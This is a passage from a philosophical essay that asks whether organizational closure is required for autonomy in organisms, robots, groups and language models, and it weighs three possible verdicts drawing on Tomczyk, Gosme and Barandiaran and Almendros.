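Physicists speak literally of waves in water, sound and light. The physical details differ, but the same relations hold between the quantities involved, and an experimenter can check for effects such as interference, in which two waves can cancel each other out. A "wave of strikes" is a comparison, because nobody expects strikes to show such effects.

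The concept of closure can apply literally in a new domain under the same conditions. Whoever claims it must name the processes or constraints there, show that they depend on one another as the definition requires, and describe an experiment that could prove the claim wrong. The delivery robot's activities meet these conditions for enabling relations, since covering its charging contacts stops them all, but calling the robot self-producing would still be a figure of speech.

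Gosme tries to meet this standard with conditions meant to apply to biological, social and artificial systems. An autonomous system must preserve some organization, which may consist entirely of relations, while continually transforming its components. A system that only accumulates material is therefore an archive and not autonomous. Unlike most writers on social closure, he also makes a falsifiable prediction. But he tests it with forecasts, which can't show that two processes sustain each other.

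A more direct experiment on a software project would be to remove its automatic tests and see whether the code gets worse, and then to see whether bad code makes the tests harder to maintain. If both happened, the code and tests would literally support each other. The closed system would still have to include the developers, because they do the maintenance.

### Functioning like an organism without being alive

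Tomczyk argues that an autonomous system doesn't have to be biologically alive. She starts with the three requirements from *Defining Agency* (individuality, being the source of one's activity, and norms of one's own), none of which refers to life. In her view, a person and a device that replaces one sense with another can together form a single system that meets all three. So can some groups, which make the norms their members follow.

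These examples depend mostly on living people, as Tomczyk acknowledges. The person supplies the intention to act, and the device has no goals without her. The examples show that an autonomous system can have non-living parts and needn't be a single organism, but not that it could do without living parts. Tomczyk leaves purely artificial systems for separate treatment, so her suggestion that an artificial autonomous system would function like an organism without being biologically alive is a conjecture.

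Tomczyk's argument also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten isn't the source of the movement. But Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk follows on this point, says that an observer can treat the whole family as the system, so that the movement comes from inside it. This makes agency too easy to find, because an observer can usually draw a boundary wide enough to include the cause. Requiring the parts to maintain one another would help exclude such cases, since the kitten depends on its mother for warmth and food but she can survive without it.

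Tomczyk's conclusion appears to conflict with Maturana and Varela's view that every physical autopoietic system is alive. If an artificial system did everything an organism does, including producing its own parts, the remaining disagreement would mostly be about the word "alive". Her view offers little support for the idea that a program could be autonomous without maintaining anything.

### Three possible verdicts

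If the argument for necessity is right, closure is a precondition for constitutive autonomy, but this is almost true by definition. The substantial claim is that only a system with closure can have norms of its own. Anyone who makes this claim has to say which kind of closure is required and explain, in reply to Villalobos and Ward, how the threat of decay gives a system a stake. They also have to accept that a synthetic cell barely able to repair itself might qualify when an AI running a large company does not.

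Barandiaran and Almendros apply this verdict to language models, denying that a language model is an autonomous agent and calling it a "library-that-talks". But they think a person and a model together can have "midtended" agency, in which the model comes closer to helping form the person's intentions than any earlier tool did. Accepting the verdict therefore doesn't require regarding language models as incapable or unimportant.

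A second view is that closure is one of several sufficient routes to autonomy. Its supporters have to name another route and show that it also gives the agent norms of its own. The candidates so far are freedom from anyone's authority, loops of causation and constitution, and prohibitions that an agent can't trade away. None of these guarantees such norms, because an abandoned program could be free from authority, a garden sprinkler could have the loops, and an engineer could supply the prohibitions. Supporters also have to show that closure is enough by itself, which *A Matter of Time* denies for agency. If they say that each route leads to a different kind of autonomy, they give up the claim that several routes lead to the same thing.

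The third verdict is that closure is only a useful comparison between machines and organisms. An engineer can accept this and still learn from cells, for instance by asking what each part of a robot depends on and what would replace it. But the engineer can't argue that a chatbot has no goals because it isn't closed, or that a robot has goals because it recharges itself. Someone who holds this view can accept that cells are literally closed, but has to explain why closure would still be only a comparison if a machine made and replaced its own parts.
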